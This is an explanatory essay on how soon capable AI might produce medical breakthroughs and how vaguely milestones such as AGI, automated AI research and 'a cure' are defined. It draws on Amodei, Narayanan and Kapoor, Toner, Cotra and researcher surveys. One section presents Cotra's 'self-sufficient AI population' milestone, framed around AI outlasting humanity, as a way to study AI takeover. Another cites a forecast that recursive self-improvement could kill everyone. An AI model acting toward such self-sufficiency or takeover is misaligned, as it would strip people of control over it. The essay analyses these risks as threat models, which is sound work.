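# How soon useful AI leads to breakthroughs and cures, and whether those milestones are well defined

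## The question and the two main answers

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already write software, answer technical questions and help scientists with parts of their research. The companies that build them expect much larger results, including cures for most diseases. Some writers expect these results 5 to 10 years after a sufficiently capable system arrives, and others expect them to take decades. A health ministry or a pension fund would plan very differently depending on which answer it accepted.

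### From software to a treatment in general use

One path from today's tools to a cure starts with an AI system that writes software under a programmer's direction. A later system runs whole research projects, picking a question, ordering experiments, reading the results and deciding what to try next. One of those projects leads to a discovery, such as a molecule that stops a protein from damaging nerve cells. A company tests the molecule in animals and then in people, and a regulator approves it. Doctors learn to prescribe it, insurers agree to pay for it, factories make enough of it, and some years later most people who need the treatment receive it.

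A forecast of when AI will lead to breakthroughs and cures has two parts. The first is the date a capability arrives, and the second is the lag between that arrival and the outcome people expect from it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster expects AI that can run research to arrive between 2027 and 2035, and puts the lag at 5 to 30 years. The treatment would then reach general use between 2032 and 2065. Knowing that the AI would arrive in 2027 would narrow that range only to between 2032 and 2057, because most of the uncertainty in this example is in the lag. The lag also depends on which AI it is measured from. A forecaster who measures from the first AI that wrote useful software will give a longer lag than one who measures from the first AI that ran a research project, even if both expect the treatment in the same year.

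Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, separates the question of when powerful AI will arrive from the question of how long breakthroughs will take after that. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he wrote that what he calls powerful AI could come as early as 2026, then set aside its timing and asked what would happen in the 5 to 10 years after it arrived. Adding that lag to 2026 gives 2031 to 2036. About fifteen months later, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, though it might also be much further off. Adding the same lag to the one-to-two-year estimate gives roughly 2032 to 2038. Changing the arrival date shifts the forecast but doesn't affect the argument about the lag.

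*AGI is not a milestone* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, shows that people can largely agree on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive and still disagree widely about how long its effects will take to follow. AGI has many competing definitions, but broadly means AI that matches people across most tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined a more competent version of o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, and granted that it would arguably count as AGI. They thought building it would require engineering improvements and further training but no scientific breakthrough, yet they expected the economic effects to take decades.

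### The short-lag view

Amodei defines powerful AI as AI that is more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks on a task, and can do anything a person can do through a computer, such as ordering materials or directing people in a laboratory. The machines that trained it could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guesses that such AI would raise the rate of major biological discoveries at least tenfold, and that medicine would therefore make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. The results he lists as likely include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminating most cancer and doubling the human lifespan. Amodei says that he did not use a rigorous method to make the list and that its details will almost certainly be wrong.

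Other writers predict short timelines because of a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez (2026) describes a company that hands much of its coding and experimenting to its current model, so the next model arrives sooner. That model takes over still more of the work, and the one after it arrives sooner again. The limiting case is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Some writers expect this to lead to an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid rise in AI capability.

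In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, published in November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit an obstacle. He thinks such rapid self-improvement would probably kill everyone, so he does not promise that it would lead to cures.

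This argument is mainly about when AI will be able to run a research programme. A system that improves itself in months could bring that date forward. The claim that it would also shorten clinical trials, or the time hospitals take to change their practice, needs separate evidence.

### The long-lag view

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that technical advances are necessary for economic impact but nowhere near sufficient. In their view, the slow part is diffusion, the spread of a working technology into general use, along with the changes in organisations, skills and rules that this requires. For example, a contactless payment card is useless until the shop has bought a reader, the staff know what to do when it fails, and the bank has settled who bears the loss if the card is stolen. Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to diffuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades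 too, however capable the models become.

They also disagree about the bottleneck in science, the step or input that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. Amodei believes that a small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology, that more intelligence would produce many more of them, and that the rest of medicine mostly follows. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that producing new findings is the bottleneck. If they are right, a large increase in AI discoveries would create a backlog at whichever step is slow.

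The support for the long-lag view is mostly historical, so its strength depends on how closely AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies. The view is also somewhat broader in scope than Amodei's medical forecast, because Narayanan and Kapoor write about the whole economy, where firms have to reorganise before they gain much from a new tool. A new drug requires less change from its users, and Amodei points out that medicines generally do get used once they are developed. A reader could consistently expect a long lag for economic growth and a shorter one for some treatments.

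Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that recursive self-improvement is possible and might have some sudden effects, and they want early warning systems for it. Even then, they expect AI to diffuse slowly.

### Positions between the two

Amodei rejects two extremes, though he is often read as the extreme optimist. One is the "singularity", in which superior intelligence transforms the world within seconds or days of its arrival. He objects that building hardware and running biological experiments take time. The other is the belief that better-than-human intelligence would add very little because data and social factors limit how fast progress can happen. He finds this equally implausible, since he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very able people would greatly speed up progress.

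Amodei stops at a tenfold gain because of serial time, the time taken by steps that must follow one another and that extra workers cannot shorten. Cells grow at their own speed, an animal experiment can take months, and many experiments make sense only after the result of an earlier one. This is why he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one, even though the first requires an average pace at least as fast. Millions of AI copies can fit more research into a decade by pursuing many lines side by side, but each line still needs a minimum number of successive rounds, and a single year may be too short for them.

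Tyler Cowen (2024), in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, agrees with much of this but expects slower progress. Cowen, an economist, thinks human imperfections and current institutional and legal constraints are more binding than Amodei does. Amodei also lists such constraints, including the legal requirements on clinical trials, but he expects them to loosen because AI might help improve the trial system or develop laboratory methods that replace some experiments on live animals. Cowen doesn't quantify his doubt, so his position is hard to test.

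### What AI systems can do at the end of 2026

Any estimate of when AI will lead to breakthroughs and cures has to start from what AI can do now. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. For example, if an apprentice gets half of all repairs right when they would take an experienced mechanic two hours, and fewer of the longer ones, his 50% time horizon is two hours, however long he takes himself. On METR's original chart, the horizon of the leading models doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). William Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems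 and found the move from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the move from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The most striking result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released on 20 November 2026 by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. The hypothesis is a conjecture of 1859 about the function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, after several independent checking programs had accepted the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge had steered the search while Claude proposed and developed arguments. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*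 (2026) quotes him as saying that "this time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Even this discovery will take time to be accepted. Alpöge and Claude needed about six weeks, Techno-Science reports in *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), but the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers awarding its million-dollar prize. Alpöge does not yet understand all the arguments in the proof. Mathematics is also close to the best case for speed, because a computer can check a finished proof within a day, while no program can certify that quickly that a molecule is safe in people.

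Models have also become good at working out unfamiliar rules. ARC-AGI-3 tests this by placing a system in game-like environments without telling it how they work. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the surrounding software also preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The 37-point difference shows that a capability score measures a model together with its software.

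AI research itself appears to have sped up at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez cites METR's overall estimate of the speed-up, which is about twofold, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3. Human researchers still control the work. Outsiders can't verify much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

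Models look less capable on ordinary professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the test. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that the real tasks AI completes there are far shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart would suggest, and that the gap is growing.

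Models are strongest where a computer can check the answer, since developers can then train them on enormous numbers of graded attempts. They are weaker where success takes judgement, or where it takes a long time to learn whether a choice was right. Choosing a research direction in medicine involves both difficulties. Amodei's definition of powerful AI therefore looks half met, because a system has helped to prove a famous unsolved theorem, but the models that Epoch tested cannot yet do a job as well as an employee.

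### The order of work for a forecast

To forecast when useful AI will lead to breakthroughs and cures, a forecaster first has to define the milestone, meaning the event or threshold being dated. "AGI" and "a cure" each have several meanings, and a forecaster who leaves them undefined can claim success or deny failure at will. The forecaster then has to estimate how much faster research goes when AI does part of the work and the rest still depends on people, instruments and living cells.

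Next come the feedback loops. AI may speed up AI research without speeding up much else, so faster model development and faster progress in laboratories and firms need separate tests. The estimate can then be checked against AI's record in science so far. Finally, the time taken by the slow steps, from molecule to patient and from a working technology to its general use, has to be estimated and added to the arrival date, with the uncertainty of each part stated.

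## Defining AGI, superintelligence and automated research

To predict when an event will happen, a forecaster has to know what would count as the event. This is fairly easy for a new bridge, because everyone means the same bridge and can see the first car cross it. Even so, two forecasters who predict when "the bridge is ready" may mean different things. If the builders finish the bridge a year before the approach road, it won't shorten anyone's journey until the road is finished too, so one forecaster may be predicting when the bridge will be complete and the other when journeys will get shorter.

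Four tests show whether an AI milestone is definite enough to date. A milestone passes the observability test if people could tell that it had arrived, at the time or soon after. It passes the single-meaning test if its name refers to one thing, so that two forecasters who give different dates really disagree. It passes the location test if the forecaster knows whether it is a property of the AI system, which a developer could measure in a laboratory, or of the world, where it also depends on what firms, hospitals and governments do with the system. It passes the consequence test if reaching it would have effects that change someone's plans.

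### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against AGI as a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI will lack two properties that made the atomic bomb a good milestone for the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built it. Nobody who saw the explosion could doubt that the project had reached its goal, and the effects came quickly, since the bomb helped to end the Second World War and then reordered world politics. Narayanan and Kapoor think many people wrongly expect that everyone will recognise AGI and that its effects will be immediate.

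One paper sorts the many definitions of AGI into three families to show why nobody would recognise it. The families are based on a system's impact on the world, its internal workings and its behaviour in controlled settings.

OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI, highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, is based on impact. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such systems would matter enormously, but they object that the definition describes the state of the world, so nobody can check it by testing a system in a laboratory. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. They think society should and will refuse, so AI could not do the whole job however capable it became. They expect similar obstacles in virtually every job. People would therefore learn that AI met the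 definition only after it had spread through the economy, too late for the definition to serve as a warning.

Definitions based on internal workings require a system to understand cause and effect, reason, plan and learn new skills as people do. Researchers can't observe these qualities directly, so they judge behaviour instead. The best-known example is the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. Developers keep finding ways to pass such tests without producing the humanlike qualities the tests are meant to detect. AI is also far better than people at some things and worse than a toddler at others, so it could transform the economy long before it was humanlike in every respect.

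Definitions based on behaviour are the most common and the easiest to check, because they rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. But developers can raise a benchmark score without making the system more useful outside the test.

All three objections arise from the same difficulty. People care about AGI because of its expected effects, but to recognise it on arrival they have to define it by properties of the system, which only loosely predict those effects. Narayanan and Kapoor explain this by distinguishing capability, the system's own ability to solve specified tasks, from power, the ability to change the environment, which depends on what people allow the system to do. They point out that Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes both. Proving theorems is a capability, while ordering materials and directing experiments are powers. If a laboratory refused to give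 a model a purchasing account, the same model couldn't order anything.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a company's announcement of AGI gives businesses and governments no reason to change their plans. The definitions of AGI fail to identify a moment of arrival whether the effects come quickly or slowly, so this conclusion also depends on a separate expectation that AI will take decades to spread. If firms adopted new systems within two years, even a loosely defined AGI would be a warning worth acting on. Late recognition is also less of a handicap than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, since governments prepare for recessions even though economists usually identify the start of one months afterwards.

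### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 tested the idea that people would know AGI when they saw it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies' claims, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

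Huang had a commercial interest in the answer. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, with 400,000 more to come. Huang had also announced AGI once before that year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

Much of the argument concerned Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that controls a model's tools and memory. The harness mattered more than how much the model reasoned. ARC Prize found that with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the more generous harness, well above its best result in the standard one.

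On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%, which is a very large improvement. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that Sol's score tripled without any change to the model. TNW adds that Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. If AGI is a property of a system, someone has to decide whether the system is the model alone or the model with its software.

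Either choice is defensible. The standard harness treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But a person playing the games remembers their reasoning from one move to the next, and any developer can switch on the features that let Astra do the same.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. How efficient Astra looks depends on the measure. In the more generous harness, it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. It looks much less efficient by cost, since the 99.9% run cost $18,817 and ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress but declined to call Astra AGI. When it launched the benchmark,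 it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age (*OpenAI says the AGI era is here*) that he expected people to find trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to another of OpenAI's definitions, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", because it doesn't specify which humans, at which tasks, or with which tools. Shortly before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AGI was a poorly defined marketing term and that declaring it would have no significance.

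Marcus's first reaction to Astra, quoted by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, was that it looked impressive and that several reports suggested a genuine advance. He objected to the inference that AGI had arrived. In an earlier dispute, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such announcements confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. Forrester counters that Marcus helped to develop one definition of AGI, then shifted the debate to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. The term is loose enough for enthusiasts to announce success early and for sceptics to put it off.

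Researchers can be given the same definition of AGI and still disagree about whether it exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers over nine days in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. The sample is small and may not represent the field.

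OpenAI also gave the same model a narrower label, which did affect its release. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests and restricted the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. The "critical" threshold concerns one kind of ability, and OpenAI had tied it to safeguards in advance.

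### Naming the change instead of the level

Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, accepts that the term "AGI" is no longer useful but defends its past usefulness. She calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. A vague term can help when the thing it describes is far off and stop helping when it is close. Although the Alps have no exact edge, telling a driver in Hamburg that they lie to the south is helpful, while telling someone in the foothills the same thing is not.

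When the term "AGI" became popular around the turn of the century, all existing AI was narrow, such as programs that read postal codes or flagged card fraud, and "general" clearly distinguished AGI from it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist interviewed in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, says common definitions of AGI shrank from everything a person can do to what a person can do at a computer, as robots continued to struggle with physical objects.

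Toner thinks today's systems meet some definitions of AGI but fall well short of others. Because AI's abilities are so uneven, a system may meet one definition years before it meets the rest. If AI had improved evenly, those gaps would be short and the differences between definitions would matter little.

She proposes that people who expect AGI to change everything should name the change they expect and what would trigger it. Fully automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. AI as adaptable as a person could cause massive and permanent job losses. AI that no longer needed people to supply energy or chips could dispense with humans, and conscious AI would have a moral claim on how people treat it. These are different events, and evidence that one is close may be weak evidence about the others.

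In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed replacing the single threshold for AGI with six levels, from "No AI" to "Superhuman". They rated ChatGPT and Gemini as "emerging" AGI. As Scientific American notes, their paper doesn't specify which tasks to test, how many a system must perform well to count as general, or how to measure the human skill used for comparison. Six levels convey more than a yes or no, but setting each boundary requires the same decisions as setting a single threshold.

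Superintelligence, roughly AI that is far smarter than humans in most or all ways, has the same weakness as AGI. Toner still finds it helpful as a direction because it is further away. But "most" and "all" are very different requirements, and the term is already becoming less clear, since 5.9% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll said that superintelligence existed. The term also doesn't indicate when a particular effect would follow, because even a system smarter than every living biologist could still have to wait for cells to grow.

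### A self-sufficient AI population

In early 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, proposed a "self-sufficient AI population" as a milestone that she hoped would leave less room for debate. This is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots that sustain them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to repair the power plants, mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips on them and put up new buildings to house the chips. Later they would have to find substitutes as materials ran short. Present systems clearly cannot do this, but Cotra thinks it is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. She suspects that many people who say AGI is already here would find that forecast absurd.

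The milestone is fairly unambiguous, because the story of everyone dying defines it far better than a phrase such as "most cognitive tasks". Reaching it depends partly on the AI system and partly on the world. AI could have every necessary skill and still fall short because people were still building the power plants themselves. Cotra considers this an advantage. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as fast as they can, with regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks adding no more than a couple of years once the capability exists, because the AI industry, unlike hospitals, is lightly regulated and eager to adopt new technology.

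The milestone is hard to observe because nobody can carry out the test. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the research and robots are common, but it isn't clear whether anyone could replace the few remaining human workers.

AI systems that needed people to run the power grid would destroy themselves if they killed everyone, but self-sufficient systems would not. Cotra chose self-sufficiency as her milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and she says that different purposes call for different milestones. This one is of little use to someone planning a health service, because AI could help to find many treatments while people still ran the power plants.

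### Automated AI research

Fully automated AI research, from Toner's list, bears more directly on when breakthroughs will come, although whether it would keep accelerating itself is a separate question. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that recursive self-improvement could have some sudden effects, but add that definitions of AGI don't capture it, since either could arrive long before the other. Full automation might therefore have consequences even if they are entirely right that AGI is not a milestone. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) holds that people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within the next few years, and cites tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

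In October 2025, OpenAI's Altman set interim goals of September 2026 for an AI research assistant at the level of an intern and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September 2026, three days after releasing Astra, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the intern goal by its own measurements. It defined a research intern as a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

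This is much more definite than AGI because the definition specifies the kind of work, the supervision and the length of the task. It leaves out how often the system must succeed and how much help it may have. OpenAI reports that people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours, and the definition calls for longer tasks of a few days. Managers would disagree about whether an intern who needed that much help was useful.

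The greater weakness is that outsiders cannot repeat the measurement, although OpenAI described its methods and called them preliminary. OpenAI set the goal, defined it, collected the data and announced the result, and it used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded. Forecasts made in 2025 of when OpenAI would have a research intern therefore depended partly on when the company would announce one.

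In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) puts the ratio at 5.7 by November. As eWeek observes, this ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. For example, five agents that each attempt the same repair count as more workdays than one agent that gets it right. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning.

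The goal for March 2028 is vaguer. OpenAI describes an automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. OpenAI could announce such a system while people still chose every line of research, which would fall well short of full automation. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) suspects that recursive self-improvement is becoming OpenAI's "new AGI". There are signs that this term is becoming vague too. In the Cybernews poll, 26.2% of researchers said that AI capable of recursive self-improvement already existed, slightly more than said the same of AGI. According to Playtech, the description they read required only that a system contribute to a better version of itself, which could then continue with less human intervention.

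A scale of automation avoids some of this confusion. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes six levels, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Anthropic estimates that more than 90% of its AI research and development is at or above AL3 ("AI collaborates"). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that the share was 26% in August 2026, up from 1% in March, by a stricter standard under which AI completes the work with only high-level human supervision. So "automated" could describe more than 90% of the work at one company or about a quarter of it. Forecasters can define a milestone that can be dated by naming the level and the share, although for now everyone has to rely on the company's own ratings.

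### Survey dates that do not fit together

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has repeatedly asked AI researchers to predict when AI will reach two milestones that should be almost the same. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the group's 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues.

One group of 1,714 respondents estimated the date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another question, which 774 people answered, was about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents to both questions were told to ignore work in which being human is an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility,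 not adoption.

The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. This gap is strange because occupations seem to consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation, or be close to it.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, people had estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had named a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Respondents may also have included physical work when thinking of occupations but not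 tasks, or may have estimated when AI would be adopted, despite the instruction not to.

If respondents were thinking of adoption or physical work, they were predicting when two different events would happen. If the order and framing of the questions caused the gap, they were predicting a single event, and their answers depended heavily on how they were asked. There is independent evidence that framing matters, since people asked for the chance of HLMI by given years put the 50% point 34 years away, while people asked for the year when it would reach given chances put it 17 years away.

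The gap has appeared in all four rounds of the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 352 researchers in the first round put full automation 122 years away. AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the fourth-round figures.

| Year of survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap in years | Source |
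|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 | *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* and Grace and colleagues |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | Grace and colleagues |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | Grace and colleagues |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | Portfolio |

The gap has narrowed since 2022 but is still more than half a century, and AI Impacts again could not explain its size. The date for full automation moved 48 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, far too much to treat it as a settled estimate. In the fourth round, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people but analysed only 1,580 replies, Portfolio reports. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies publish less than they did. The respondents also answered about 21 months before Astra appeared.

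The 2023 answers also contain a smaller inconsistency. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize problems. That is three years after they expected machines to be able to do every task. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, appeared in November 2026, though a mathematician steered the search.

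Comparisons between surveys need similar care. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that also used the initials HLMI, but for most respondents they stood for human-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that together could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This definition did not require machines to do every task, or to work more cheaply than people.

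The Forecasting Research Institute avoids arguments over whether a milestone has arrived by asking its expert panel to predict how the panel itself will vote. The votes are easy to count, but readers can mistake a forecast of them for a forecast of the event. The institute had to correct its own report for this reason, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. The corrected sentence says the average expert expects 23% of the panel to judge, by 2030, that AI has most closely followed a "rapid" scenario. An expert could be certain of that percentage and still think the rapid scenario very unlikely.

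## Defining a cure and a century of progress

Patients want to know when there will be a treatment, so a date for AGI is of little use to them. Cures should make better milestones than AGI because people can observe them, but the best-known promises of cures are vague about what would count as keeping them.

### The promises in their authors' words

Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In April 2025 the American television programme 60 Minutes asked him whether AI could end disease. "I think that's within reach. Maybe within the next decade or so," he replied (quoted in Fanatical Futurist, 2025). In the same interview he said that "one day maybe" AI would help to cure all diseases, without giving a date. ETV Bharat's *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years* leaves the "or so" out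 of its title.

"Within reach" could mean that researchers know which molecule to try, or that any pharmacy can supply it. CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* reports his similarly ambiguous claim that AI might cut the time needed to design a drug from ten years to months or weeks. The usual ten-year figure includes trials in people, so a listener could easily take this as a promise of finished medicines within weeks.

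Hassabis has since varied both the outcome and the date. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that he expected a new golden era of discovery in 10 to 15 years. In May he told Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* that Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company he founded, aimed to cure "hundreds of diseases". Doctors recognise several thousand rare diseases alone, so hundreds would be a small part of the total. Yet when Isomorphic raised $5 billion, its stated mission was to "Solve All Disease", according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Solve All Disease?*

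Hassabis had said that Isomorphic would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, as CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* reports. A one-year delay at one company is weak evidence about whether AI can end disease. But anyone can check a forecast that trials will begin by a certain date, unlike a claim that the end of disease is within reach.

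Altman replaced the date with an amount of computing power. In September 2025, The Independent reports, he wrote that "maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer". Ten gigawatts is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Even if OpenAI built that much capacity, he claimed only that AI might work out a method, which would not require any patient to have recovered.

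Amodei is more careful, because he separates developing a cure from eradicating a disease. He also hopes that when today's children grow up, disease will sound to them the way scurvy, smallpox or bubonic plague sounds to people now. Of these three, only smallpox no longer exists outside laboratories. Vitamin C prevents and cures scurvy, but badly nourished people still get it. Antibiotics cure plague if patients receive them early, but people still catch it every year.

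*Levers for Biological Progress*, published by Asimov Press, summarises his forecast for cancer as "the elimination of most cancers", but "most" could refer to types, cases or deaths. Cancer is more than a hundred diseases. In Britain, breast, prostate, lung and bowel cancer make up about half of all cases, so ending those four would remove about half the cases but leave most of the types.

### Several dates for one cure

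For an individual patient, "cure" may mean remission, in which tests no longer find the disease, although it can return. Cancer statistics often use five-year survival instead, which counts people who are alive five years after diagnosis even if they are still ill. A drug company may use the word for an approved product, and a health ministry may use it for the end of new cases. For the same disease, these milestones can be decades apart.

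Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, and the last natural case occurred 181 years later, in 1977. The vaccine protected people from infection but did little for those who were already seriously ill. The United States approved its first drug specifically for treating smallpox in 2018, so a forecaster who defined the cure as an approved drug would have dated it four decades after the disease had disappeared.

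A cure for hepatitis C is clearly defined as having no detectable virus in the blood 12 weeks after treatment ends. Since about 2014, tablets taken for two or three months have cured more than 95% of patients. Yet the World Health Organization estimates that about 50 million people still have the infection. Many don't know they have it, and those who recover can catch it again.

Acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, the most common childhood cancer, has no single date of cure. In 1948 Sidney Farber, a doctor in Boston, reported remissions in children, but they lasted only months. By the early 1970s about half the children in the best trials survived long term, and in rich countries about 90% now live at least five years. Most of this improvement came from successive trials in which doctors learned how to combine and time existing drugs. A forecaster could reasonably date the cure to the 1970s, to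 the 2000s or to some future year when the remaining children survive too.

"All disease" is even harder to define because the list of diseases keeps changing. COVID-19 was not on it in 2018. In 2017, American cardiologists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure, which raised the share of American adults counted as having it from about 32% to 46% without any change in their health.

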